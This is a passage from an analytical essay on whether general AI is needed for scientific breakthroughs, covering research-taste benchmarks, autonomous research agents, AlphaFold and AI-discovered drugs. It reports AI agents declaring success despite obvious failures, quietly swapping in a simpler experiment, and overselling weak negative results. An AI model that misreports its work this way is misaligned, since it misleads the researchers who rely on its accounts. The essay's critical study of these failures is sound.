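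Hong and Page also published a theorem, but the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that its assumptions make the conclusion trivial. The theorem assumes that wherever a solver gets stuck below the highest score, some other solver can make progress. The random group can be large enough to include all the solvers it needs, while the group of the best consists in effect of copies of one solver. The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, but Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) found that the best solvers can beat the random group when scores are less random, so that skill on one problem carries over to similar ones.

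The simulation shows that very simple solvers, much narrower than any useful AI tool, can together do better than any one of them. But Hong and Page supplied the problem, a score that every solver could use, and a rule for taking turns, so most of the integration was finished before the simulation began. A group of tools searching for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease would have no such score.

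### When most of the members are tools

Everyone in these groups was generally intelligent, as in the organisations to which Drexler compares his AI services. They could explain a result, ask what a colleague meant and change plans. Studies of such groups can show that no member needs to understand everything, but not how much of the groups' success came from dividing the work and how much from the members' general intelligence.

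Seifert and Hutchins distinguish detecting an error from diagnosing and correcting it, which helps show what a group would lose if tools replaced most of its members. They describe a novice who had to work out how far west a ship could go and still return to harbour by four o'clock. It was noon, and the ship was already west of the harbour. He measured four hours' sailing from the harbour, which left no time to come back. A simple program could have rejected that answer. To help him, a more experienced sailor had to see which question he had answered instead.

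Many of the roles that hold a scientific group together have already gone to fixed procedures, at least in part.

| Role | Fixed procedure | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass results on | Shared file formats and databases | Notice that two laboratories use one label for different things |
| Make results comparable | Written protocols | Recognise when a protocol doesn't suit the case |
| Decide which results count | Statistical thresholds, such as five standard deviations in particle physics | Look for faults that the statistics leave out |
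| Divide effort among known options | Adaptive trials, which assign more patients to the treatments that are doing best | Think of options that aren't on the list |
| Reorganise after a surprise | Backup plans for foreseen failures | Nearly everything else |

A result can pass a strict statistical threshold and still be wrong. In 2011 the OPERA team reported that neutrinos sent from CERN to Italy had arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. The difference was about six standard deviations, more than physicists usually require for a discovery. Most physicists doubted the result because it conflicted with relativity, and months later the team traced the main fault to a loose fibre-optic cable.

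Replacing people with tools also leaves fewer chances to catch such mistakes. Ten people form 45 pairs, and either member of a pair can question what the other passes on. If tools replace eight of them, 28 of the pairs consist of two tools, and an error that nobody foresaw can pass between them unnoticed. Designers can reduce this risk by having two independently built tools do the same task and comparing the results. But a disagreement, like a large triangle on the chart, shows only that something is wrong.

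A few people could therefore run a large collection of tools, such as the services Drexler describes, if most of the work followed settled procedures and the tools reported their failures. In a new field with few settled procedures, the same people would have to resolve most misunderstandings themselves, and this would limit how fast the work could go.

Those people would also need training. Seifert and Hutchins note that a working team has to train newcomers while it does its job, and that the sailors they studied learned to recognise bad bearings partly by taking bearings themselves. If tools do the routine work in a laboratory, beginners may lose the tasks from which senior scientists learned how things go wrong. Laboratories could keep some of that work for training, but the tools would then save less time.

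## Tests of whether AI can choose problems and carry research through

Somebody has to decide what a laboratory should investigate before it can give work to tools or beginners. Defenders of the requirement claim argue that narrow tools can't make this decision, because each starts from a problem that people have already formulated. Researchers have recently begun to test how well broader AI systems choose problems and whether those systems can then carry a project through to a result.

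### What a solver needs

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, describe an ordinary AI task as having five parts:

*Q* = (*P*, *R*, *G*, *T*, *V*)

*P* is the problem, *R* is the form in which the system represents it, *G* is the goal, *T* is the set of tools, and *V* is the evaluator, which decides whether an answer is good enough. A solver can search a vast number of answers, but somebody has to supply all five parts first. More searching won't help if the representation leaves out the variable that matters, or if two explanations predict the same result for every available measurement. The paper promotes its authors' own research systems, but this point is true whether or not those systems work.

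Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve needs a problem written as code and a way to score answers. In 2025 it found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. People had supplied the goal (fewer multiplications), the search space (methods that a program can write down) and the score (the number of multiplications, provided the answer is right). If moving numbers in and out of memory had taken most of the computing time, AlphaEvolve couldn't have discovered this, because the score didn't measure it.

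Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, looks for three conditions when choosing problems for AI. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes them: a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn the structure of that space, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding met all three. An average protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and biologists had already worked out about 150,000 structures that AlphaFold could learn from. Hassabis also wants problems whose solution opens up new branches of research, and AlphaFold played no part in judging whether protein folding would do so.

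### The Einstein test

Hassabis thinks that asking the right question is the hardest part of science and that current AI systems can't do it. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* calls this the "Einstein test" and gives the cutoff as 1911. Hassabis also asks whether AI could invent a game as elegant as Go, instead of just a new strategy for playing it. Nobody has written a score for elegance, so a program can't check for it as it can check for a win at Go.

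With either cutoff, the training text would already contain part of the question, because Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects in 1907, and general relativity grew out of it. A failure could also be hard to interpret, because a model trained only on text from before 1910 would have far less to learn from than today's models. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* reports that some researchers are nevertheless testing whether language models trained only on historical knowledge can retrace major discoveries.

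Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models will fail at this kind of discovery for a structural reason. He distinguishes abduction, which proposes a new explanation, from deduction, which works out what a theory implies, and induction, which generalises from many observations. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and deduction couldn't have produced his premises because it starts from them. Zahavy concludes that a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's premises but couldn't propose the premises themselves.

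His argument shows that discovery takes more than deduction and induction. It doesn't show that language models can't do the rest. They do propose explanations, and Co-Scientist gave José Penadés five. He may be right that they can't come up with premises as radical as Einstein's. But almost every human scientist would also fail the Einstein test, and developing a drug such as rentosertib didn't require a new theory of physics.

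### Four obstacles in the natural sciences

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe obstacles that affect more ordinary research. They think AI works well as an assistant, and they exempt mathematics, where a program can check a proof in seconds. Their main example is the search for a solid electrolyte, a material that carries ions through a battery in place of a liquid.

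| Obstacle | In the search for an electrolyte |
|---|---|
| People choose problems that are easy to measure and ignore the rest (the McNamara fallacy) | A system improves conductivity because someone told it to, though ease of manufacture may matter more |
| Published papers leave out practical know-how and failures | Several groups may have tried a material and quietly dropped it |
| Training on human preferences makes a model's answers more alike | Models may keep suggesting familiar families of materials |
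| Most tests score single answers and include no feedback from experiments | A model that predicts conductivity well may be no help in making the material |

Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the models converged on similar hypotheses. They also cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 per cent.

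These obstacles support the case for general AI less than they may seem to. The preference for measurable problems comes partly from the people who use AI, so it would persist if they were directing a general system. The know-how is missing partly because records are scarce. Google DeepMind describes "skills", text files in which scientists write down how to do a task so that an AI system can follow the instructions. Bisht and colleagues report a 2016 study in which a narrow model that had learned from unpublished failed experiments was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making one family of crystals.

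### Do models share researchers' taste?

Research taste is the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it in AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through a task in steps. The agents ran on six models and could search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. They wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in those areas in 2026.

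Human papers also differ from one another, so Zhong and colleagues used the similarity among the 2026 papers as the human level. The agents reached about 26 per cent of that level in the literature they cited and 18 per cent in their ideas.

To allow ideas to be compared, a language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A match counts for more under a heading where matches are rare. If a share *p* of human papers match another human paper under a heading, that heading's weight is −log₂ *p*. In machine-learning systems, 28 per cent of human papers matched another on the problem, but only 4 per cent on the approach. The weights are therefore about 1.8 and 4.6, so matching an approach counts about two and a half times as much as matching a problem.

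Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents find a field's directions but seldom its concrete approaches. In one comparison, they assigned topics to agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and let them read one another's proposals. The agents took up most of the tasks and methods common in the field, but only about half of its pairings of task and method.

The conclusion holds better for broad directions than for specific problems. In machine-learning systems, agents that ran on the same model and were assigned topics matched the problem in 1.8 per cent of the human papers and the approach in 0.1 per cent. That is a sixteenth of the human level for problems and a fortieth for approaches.

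Eleven reviewers also rated 192 documents, half of them proposals and half human papers, without being told which were which. Out of 100, they gave the proposals 50 for expected success and the papers 71. Their scores for presentation differed by only about four points. However, the reviewers correctly guessed that 86 per cent of the proposals came from AI, which may have influenced their ratings. The six models also didn't include the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

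Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models, including some leading ones, a simpler task. Each question described a machine-learning project and its results, then offered two next steps, one that the project's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders.

The models chose the authors' direction, whichever option came first, for 45 to 67.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Always choosing the option closer in wording to the project's description would have matched the authors 80 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models. A very simple narrow tool would therefore have beaten the models on this test without having what most people would call taste.

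In a small pilot, ten people answered some of the same questions and chose the authors' direction 61 per cent of the time. They saw each pair in only one order. On a comparable scale, where a model gets half credit for a pair if its answer changed with the order, the models score between 54 and 76 per cent. The comparison is rough because the people saw only 23 of the pairs, but it gives no sign that people agree with the authors much more than models do.

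Models can also learn to predict what other researchers will value. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the number of citations it can expect. They trained a language model on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to pick the more cited paper in each pair. The training raised its accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. It did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a broad model without this training, scored 81.6 per cent on the main test.

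Tong and colleagues then used their model as a judge to train a second model to propose follow-up research. The judge compared each idea with others, and training rewarded the second model for ideas that won. Its ideas ranked above those from models without this training. But they have no citations yet, so their impact is still a prediction.

### Is a popular question a good question?

All these tests compare AI's choices with what other researchers did, recommended or cited, which is an imperfect measure of good problem choice. Trehan and Chopra point out that citations reflect a laboratory's visibility, a journal's prestige and the authors' connections more than the quality of the research. In the *IdeaTaste* experiment, Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100.

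A community can also be wrong. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that was impossible under the accepted theory. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but he later won a Nobel Prize for it. An AI system that accurately predicted what crystallographers would value in 1982 would probably have advised him to work on something else.

Even when the community is right about which question is most promising, that question may not need another researcher. In Kitcher's example, a system that always predicted the majority's choice would assign all 20 chemists to X-ray work and none to building models.

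Agreement with other researchers is still some evidence that a proposal is promising. Reviewers expected proposals that matched a human paper to succeed more often than those that didn't, so most of the unmatched proposals probably weren't neglected opportunities. But the reviewers belong to the same research community and may share its blind spots.

A better test would carry out both popular and unpopular proposals and compare the results. This has happened on a small scale. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a study in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the models' ideas lost their advantage once people had carried out the projects.

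### An agent that writes its own question

Fujimura let an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol choose a question and research it, and he reported every result instead of selecting the best. He described the area in a sentence or two as societal problems that could be studied with open data. The agent had to list recent technologies, look for decisions in other fields that those technologies made possible, and write at least a dozen questions. It then discarded questions that failed certain checks, such as those whose answers follow from the definitions, and scored the rest. A different model criticised the five best, and the agent made the final choice.

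In all five runs, the agent went from choosing a question to finishing a paper without research advice from a person. The runs produced 77 candidate questions. AI reviewers who saw only the papers judged them to be at or near the standard of a conference workshop, which is easier to get into than a main conference. Fujimura registered four of the runs in advance and added the earlier pilot run after seeing the results of three of them.

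The 13 practice runs before these may be more informative. When the instructions named no area, the agent considered two questions, chose a classical probability puzzle and finished in 12 minutes, though it had three hours. In another run, the instructions set the field as computer science and limited the agent's storage and computing time. Seven of its 15 questions were about data storage, compression or avoiding repeated work, so it seems to have drawn those topics from those limits. When Fujimura changed the instructions to suggest societal problems, 14 of 15 questions were about subjects such as energy, health and disasters.

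Fujimura also changed other instructions and sometimes the model, so these runs weren't controlled experiments. They still suggest that very few words from a person can greatly influence the choice of problem. In the five final runs, the agent formulated specific questions, but Fujimura had chosen the area and written the procedure for telling good questions from bad ones. Anyone using the same procedure in another field would have to decide whether its standards fit.

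### Rediscovering known findings

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, took their questions from three papers that a leading AI conference had selected for oral presentation. They hid the findings, blocked internet access, and measured what share the agents could rediscover. The agents had to decide for themselves which hypotheses and experiments to pursue.

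Du and Chung mainly tested Station, a simulated research community of six agents running on models from three companies. The agents choose their own directions and publish results for one another. An additional agent supervises them and makes them stick to their plans for a minimum period. At regular intervals, the agents also have to reconsider whether their work is worth continuing. The table shows the percentage of findings that Station and two other systems each recovered.

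| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI system trained on a puzzle game plan ahead? | 75.8 | 6.1 | 6.1–19.2 |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4 | 33.3 | 32.4–37.0 |
| How do certain neural networks represent time? | 41.9 | 6.7 | 0–11.1 |

The models may have learned about some of the findings in training, since one of the papers dates from 2025. But AI Scientist-v2 ran on the same models and recovered much less, so memory alone can't explain Station's lead. The way Station organises the work also matters, since its score on the puzzle-game question dropped from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent without the supervisor and the periodic reconsideration.

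Station did worst on the question about time, where agents had to train the networks themselves and had the most freedom. The agents often worked on improving the networks' memory, which is easy to measure, and neglected how the networks forget. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. They also found that agents spent a lot of effort on directions that human researchers consider uninteresting.

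### Carrying a project through

A good question still needs a suitable experiment and someone who can tell when the experiment isn't working. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea all the way to a paper with as little human help as possible. Language models combined ideas from published papers, and the researchers asked those papers' authors which combinations were worth trying, but three of the four attempts failed.

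In one failed attempt, the agents were supposed to combine two existing methods in a new way. Training was so slow that it was only 1 per cent complete when the agent reached a time limit. The agent then switched to a simpler, standard method, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra also saw agents declare success despite obvious failures, forget earlier decisions and design weak experiments. The successful attempt produced a paper on why a certain way of detecting harmful requests to chatbots fails. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted the paper, one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions.

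Those agents used models from 2025. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with newer models. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

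The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It suggested directions close to those of the original researchers, then rejected its own hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as important findings. In both cases it gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards.

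The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They had also spent months on the question, while the agent had less than a week. But the agent used less than half of its budget for running the model and stopped hours before the deadline, so lack of time doesn't explain the poor results.

The agent also regularly asked other AI systems to review its drafts, and they noticed many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. It mostly responded by adding caveats when it should have designed a better experiment. Seifert and Hutchins made a similar distinction between detecting and correcting errors in their study of navigators.

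Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost all the same failures. Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail, and both companies have since introduced newer models. Still, the results support part of the tool premise. Even broad models that could do all the engineering lacked the judgement to finish these projects well, and narrower models would presumably have done no better.

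### Who framed the problem?

Companies have also announced discoveries that seem to go beyond these tests. In at least three well-known cases, people had already partly or fully framed the problem.

José Penadés chose the problem and described it to Co-Scientist, so the system saved no time on choosing it. Its top-ranked hypothesis, which matched his team's unpublished result, was that genetic elements in some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. His group had reported in 2023 that these elements take tails from viruses, so part of the answer was already published. Co-Scientist might still have saved years on finding the answer.

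In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group of scientists in Copenhagen objected, saying that they had studied the system for four years and shared their findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If they are right, scientists had already recognised that the system was worth studying, and the question is how much Claude added.

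OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, all written by a model it hadn't released. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. The Next Web's article *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* mentions results on the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture, subjects mathematicians had been working on for decades. We can't tell from the number of manuscripts who chose the other problems, and checking a proof by computer doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting.

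The following month, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems had helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. Mathematicians would still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked was the Riemann Hypothesis. VentureBeat adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Hassabis would like AI to be able to come up with conjectures like the Riemann Hypothesis, and proving an existing one, though an extraordinary achievement, would not meet that standard.

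### What success by broad models would show

If agents soon choose good problems and complete the research as well as experts do, that would show that AI can formulate problems. For this to support the claim that AI's transformative benefits require general intelligence, it would also have to be true that narrower systems couldn't do the same work and that people couldn't do it well or fast enough.

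Some narrow systems already do part of this work. King describes Adam, a robot that he and his colleagues built to study yeast genetics. Adam represented biological knowledge and rival hypotheses in formal logic. It chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory equipment and revised the probability of each hypothesis. It made new discoveries this way years before today's language models existed.

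Choosing an experiment can be a simple calculation if a program has a list of all the possible explanations and what each predicts. With eight equally likely explanations, experiments that each rule out half of those remaining find the right one in three steps. Testing one explanation at a time takes 4.4 steps on average. If the truth isn't among the eight, neither method will find it. People had to choose Adam's field and give it the background knowledge, so Adam is evidence that a narrow system can form hypotheses, but not that one can choose among fields.

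Whether people can choose problems fast enough depends on how long the rest of the research takes. Fujimura's agent had 14 hours for each run. If a researcher needs two hours to frame a question, one person can start four runs in a working day. At that rate, keeping 1,000 agents busy around the clock would take about 430 people. That could be a serious limit in computer science or mathematics, where agents can finish quickly, but it hardly matters for a drug that has to go through a 52-week trial.

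In medicine, general AI would help more by choosing better questions than by choosing questions faster. If the share of drug projects that succeed rose from 7 to 14 per cent because researchers picked better targets, each success would cost roughly half as much. But there is little evidence that AI chooses better than experts. In one encouraging case, reported by Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, and Co-Scientist picked three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked in human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. But even if Co-Scientist were no better than Peltz at picking drugs, there would be a 30 per cent chance that the two working drugs would both be among its three.

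## Evidence from laboratories that use specialised AI

In most laboratories that use AI, people choose the problems and the AI does one or two of the steps. Opponents of AGI recommend this arrangement, and it has been in use long enough for economists and others to study the results. AlphaFold 2 is the most useful case to study because it does one well-defined job and arrived suddenly.

### What biologists did with the predicted structures

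Working out the structure of a single protein by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 Google DeepMind put about 365,000 predicted structures online for free, and a year later it had added predictions for nearly every known protein. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treat the release as a natural experiment. About 8 per cent of the proteins they followed already had an experimental structure, so biologists learned little from a prediction. If the predictions were useful, research on the proteins without an experimental structure should have grown faster after 2021 than research on those that had one.

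Hill and Stein counted papers on each of 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that reported structures. Until the release, research on proteins with solved structures and on those without grew at about the same rate. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins. By 2024 the difference was 35 to 40 per cent.

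These figures are relative, so they show the direction of research more clearly than its speed. If biologists had been publishing 1,000 papers a year on solved proteins and 100 on unsolved ones, a relative rise of 20 per cent in papers on unsolved proteins could mean 1,000 and 120 papers, in which case biology has sped up, or 833 and 100, in which case it has slowed down.

In one of Hill and Stein's examples, AlphaFold predicted protein structures, and researchers connected one of them to a question they had been working on for years. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold supplied the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. Pauli's team guessed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and confirmed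 this with further experiments.

AlphaFold probably caused most of the overall shift, though selection could explain some of it. The solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers before the release, and biologists may have been losing interest in them anyway. But the timing fits AlphaFold, and papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50 per cent more often. Hill and Stein also looked at very short proteins, because AlphaFold's database leaves out those with fewer than 15 amino acids. Research grew faster on the ones just long enough to be included, though the sample was too small to say by how much.

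AlphaFold didn't replace experiments. Structural biologists kept solving structures at the same rate, and many now use a prediction to start interpreting their X-ray data. They have good reasons to keep checking the predictions. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that about 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold places with very high confidence are in the wrong position. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) adds that the predictions are much less accurate for flexible proteins and those in cell membranes, and that many experimental scientists without training in bioinformatics have struggled to use such tools.

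*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports a less encouraging result about the direction of research. Where AlphaFold 2 gave usable predictions for a whole protein, the number of experimental structures rose by 41 per cent, and follow-up structures of proteins that biologists had already studied rose by 64 per cent. So experimenters moved closer to existing knowledge, as Gans's earlier theory predicts for AI of moderate ability. This is compatible with Hill and Stein's result, because they count papers about everything except structures. Researchers who use structures moved further from existing knowledge, even though those who determine them moved closer to it.

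### Where the effect stopped

Hill and Stein found no rise in published tests of whether candidate drug molecules bind to the newly predicted proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished. But researchers had plenty of proteins to try. By one US government programme's estimate, as many as 4,500 proteins might respond to drugs, and approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of them.

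Hill and Stein tentatively suggest that knowing a protein's structure isn't enough to prompt drug research. Nobody will pay to screen molecules against a protein until biologists know what it does and how it contributes to a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking the newly predicted proteins to disease increased sharply from about 2023, so the drug research may only be delayed.

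A general system might have worked out the functions of these proteins sooner, but it would also have needed experiments, and three years is too short to conclude that people have failed.

### More papers on fewer topics

AlphaFold is only one tool, but Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of AI across six natural sciences in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025, and trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which ones used AI. It identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Most of these date from before chatbots and used narrow methods, such as programs that classify images, so the study is mainly about narrow tools.

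Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, the figure Bisht and colleagues cite, and received 4.84 times as many citations. These differences don't show that AI made scientists more productive or more cited. Well-funded laboratories can afford both AI and more papers. Prolific authors are also more likely to be counted as users, because a scientist counts as one only by publishing a paper that mentions AI. If such papers were scattered at random at a rate of 0.75 per cent, someone with 30 papers would have a 20 per cent chance of having at least one, compared with 7 per cent for someone with 10, even if AI had no effect on output. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which addresses some of these problems, but they say they can't fully establish cause.

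To measure the range of topics, they turned each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The extent of a batch of papers is

*E* = max |*p*ᵢ − *c*|

where *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i* and *c* is the average position of the batch. AI papers had a median extent 4.63 per cent smaller than other papers.

The abstract describes this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, and others have repeated that description. But the figure compares two sets of papers and doesn't measure a decline over time. The difference could arise solely because scientists adopt AI for topics that have enough data. For example, 95 of 100 topics might have enough data for AI to be useful. If half the scientists working on each of those 95 adopted AI and nobody changed topic, the AI papers would cover 95 topics and the other papers would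 cover all 100, so the range of topics studied would not have shrunk. Hao and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation, because the availability of data was the main predictor of where scientists used AI.

The worry behind the figure is still reasonable. If AI users do publish more and get promoted sooner, ambitious young scientists will move to subjects with plenty of data. AlphaFold may have had the opposite effect on biologists because its predictions serve as data on proteins that had none. Whether a specialised tool narrows research may therefore depend on whether it uses data or supplies it. At present, people and funders also have to decide which missing data are worth collecting.

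### Knowing which leads to drop

A tool that suggests drug targets is available to any company that can pay for it, but Tranchero (2023) argues in *Finding Diamonds in the Rough* that it helps newcomers least. A company can pursue only a few leads and most are worthless, so predictions are more useful to a company that can tell which ones to ignore.

In this invented example, a tool produces 1,000 leads, of which 20 are real, and each company can afford to follow up 20. A company without expertise picks at random and finds 0.4 real leads on average. A company whose scientists recognise 80 per cent of the real leads and reject 90 per cent of the false ones is left with 114 leads, 16 of them real, so it finds 2.8 on average by following up 20. If the tool improves so that 40 of its 1,000 leads are real, the first company finds 0.8 and the second finds 5, and the gap between them widens from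 2.4 real leads to 4.2.

This is evidence that people with deep knowledge of one field supply something the tools lack, and it suggests that narrow tools make such people more valuable. It doesn't show that only people can supply that knowledge. A general system that knew the field as well as the scientists do could presumably filter leads too, and so might a second narrow tool if it could learn from a good record of past failures.

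A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers claimed to find the same pattern in a large materials laboratory, but it is not reliable evidence. MIT, where he was a doctoral student, said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

### How the drugs have done in trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials*, a 2024 study of companies built around AI, reports that AI-discovered drugs had a success rate of 80 to 90 per cent in phase 1 and 40 per cent in phase 2. According to ProMarket, the Boston Consulting Group analysed about two dozen molecules for the study, and the historical success rates are about half in phase 1 and 40 per cent in phase 2.

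Nobody can say yet whether the 40 per cent success rate means these drugs do better in phase 2. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites the data company PitchBook, which puts the industry's average phase 2 success rate at 29 per cent but counted only 10 completed trials by AI companies. Four successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true rate between about 12 and 74 per cent.

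The phase 1 result looks more solid, and it matters if it holds up. By ProMarket's norms, of 100 drugs entering trials, 50 pass phase 1 and 20 of those pass phase 2. If 85 pass phase 1 and the phase 2 pass rate stays the same, 34 pass both. But 51 drugs then fail in phase 2 instead of 30, and failure costs more in phase 2 than in phase 1. This fits Koller's view that the molecules have improved but the choice of targets hasn't.

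As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a page by IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drugmakers. Rentosertib is the furthest along. Work on others has stopped. The drug developer Schrödinger, for example, halted one of its drugs in August 2025 after two deaths that it linked to the treatment. AI companies may also have started with well-understood targets to show investors quick results, which would skew these figures.

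### Is intelligence the bottleneck?

Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, argues that the debate about what kind of intelligence cures need starts from the false assumption that a lack of intelligence holds them back. In her summary of the essay, she calls cures "data-limited, regulation-limited, and incentive-limited". She is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so, like the AI companies, she isn't neutral.

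Javorsky argues that medical knowledge used to double every 50 years and by some estimates now doubles every 73 days, yet cancer deaths and new drug approvals have stayed roughly flat. She says there are already more good scientists than laboratories can equip, and that AI does well where it has either complete rules, as in chess, or plentiful good data, neither of which biology offers. Hospitals designed their records for billing, and up to 70 per cent of biomedical findings may not replicate, so a model trained on them also learns their errors. Diseases also progress at their own pace, and some useful drugs make no money. AI helped find the antibiotic halicin, which researchers validated in 2020, but Javorsky says patients still can't get it because antibiotics are unprofitable.

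The first argument is the weakest. Doubling every 73 days would mean 32 times as much knowledge each year, so the estimate can only be about the volume of text or data, which isn't a measure of understanding. Cancer deaths haven't really stayed flat either. The age-adjusted death rate in the United States has fallen by about a third since 1991, in large part because people stopped smoking. The arguments about data and incentives are much stronger, because a drug doesn't reach patients if no company will sell it, no matter who or what designed it.

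The natural reply is that a general system would invent better measurements, laboratory models and trials, as Amodei wants from his virtual biologist, as well as analyse existing data. Javorsky's own list of obstacles supports this reply. She says the most valuable technical problem in medicine is to validate surrogate biomarkers, measurements that show early on whether a treatment will work. She also wants better substitutes for mice, because by her figure 97 per cent of cures in mice fail in people. Both are research problems that take some kind of intelligence to solve.

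Trial design is another example. For a standard trial with two groups, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 16/*e*²

where *e* is the drug's average effect divided by the ordinary variation between patients. Suppose a drug has an effect of 1 in the 30 per cent of patients it suits and none in the rest. The average effect is 0.3, so the trial needs about 178 patients per group. If a test could pick out the right patients, it would need 16. At ten eligible patients a month, recruitment would drop from about three years to eleven months, even though only three in ten could take part. Javorsky and her critics agree that many good drugs probably fail for want of such a test. But a blood test for one drug is a narrow tool, and finding it takes samples from patients as well as ingenuity.

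In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo calls Amodei's idea of one-year trials a common but flawed view and agrees with Javorsky on which barriers are largest.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims companies make for language models, takes a position in between. In *F Cancer*, he accepts Javorsky's points about incentives and the naivety of technology companies, but thinks she underrates how much better the algorithms need to be. Today's models learned mostly from human language, and in his view beating cancer will take both economic reform and deeper AI that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology. In the short term, he expects the largest gains to come from giving people better tools. His call for deeper AI puts him closer to the requirement claim than Javorsky is, though an AI that reasons well about three sciences needn't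 be able to do most other intellectual work.

### The most that faster thinking could save

Hill and Stein say a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop. The table divides a twelve-year project into thinking, laboratory work and trials. This division is a rough assumption, and it gives thinking a generous share because it counts the regulator's entire review as thinking.

| Stage | Thinking | Laboratory | Trials | Total years |
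|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target and confirm its role | 0.5 | 1.5 | – | 2 |
| Find and improve a molecule | 0.5 | 1.5 | – | 2 |
| Test it in animals | 0.25 | 0.75 | – | 1 |
| Test it in people, phases 1 to 3 | 0.75 | – | 5.25 | 6 |
| Regulatory review | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 12 |

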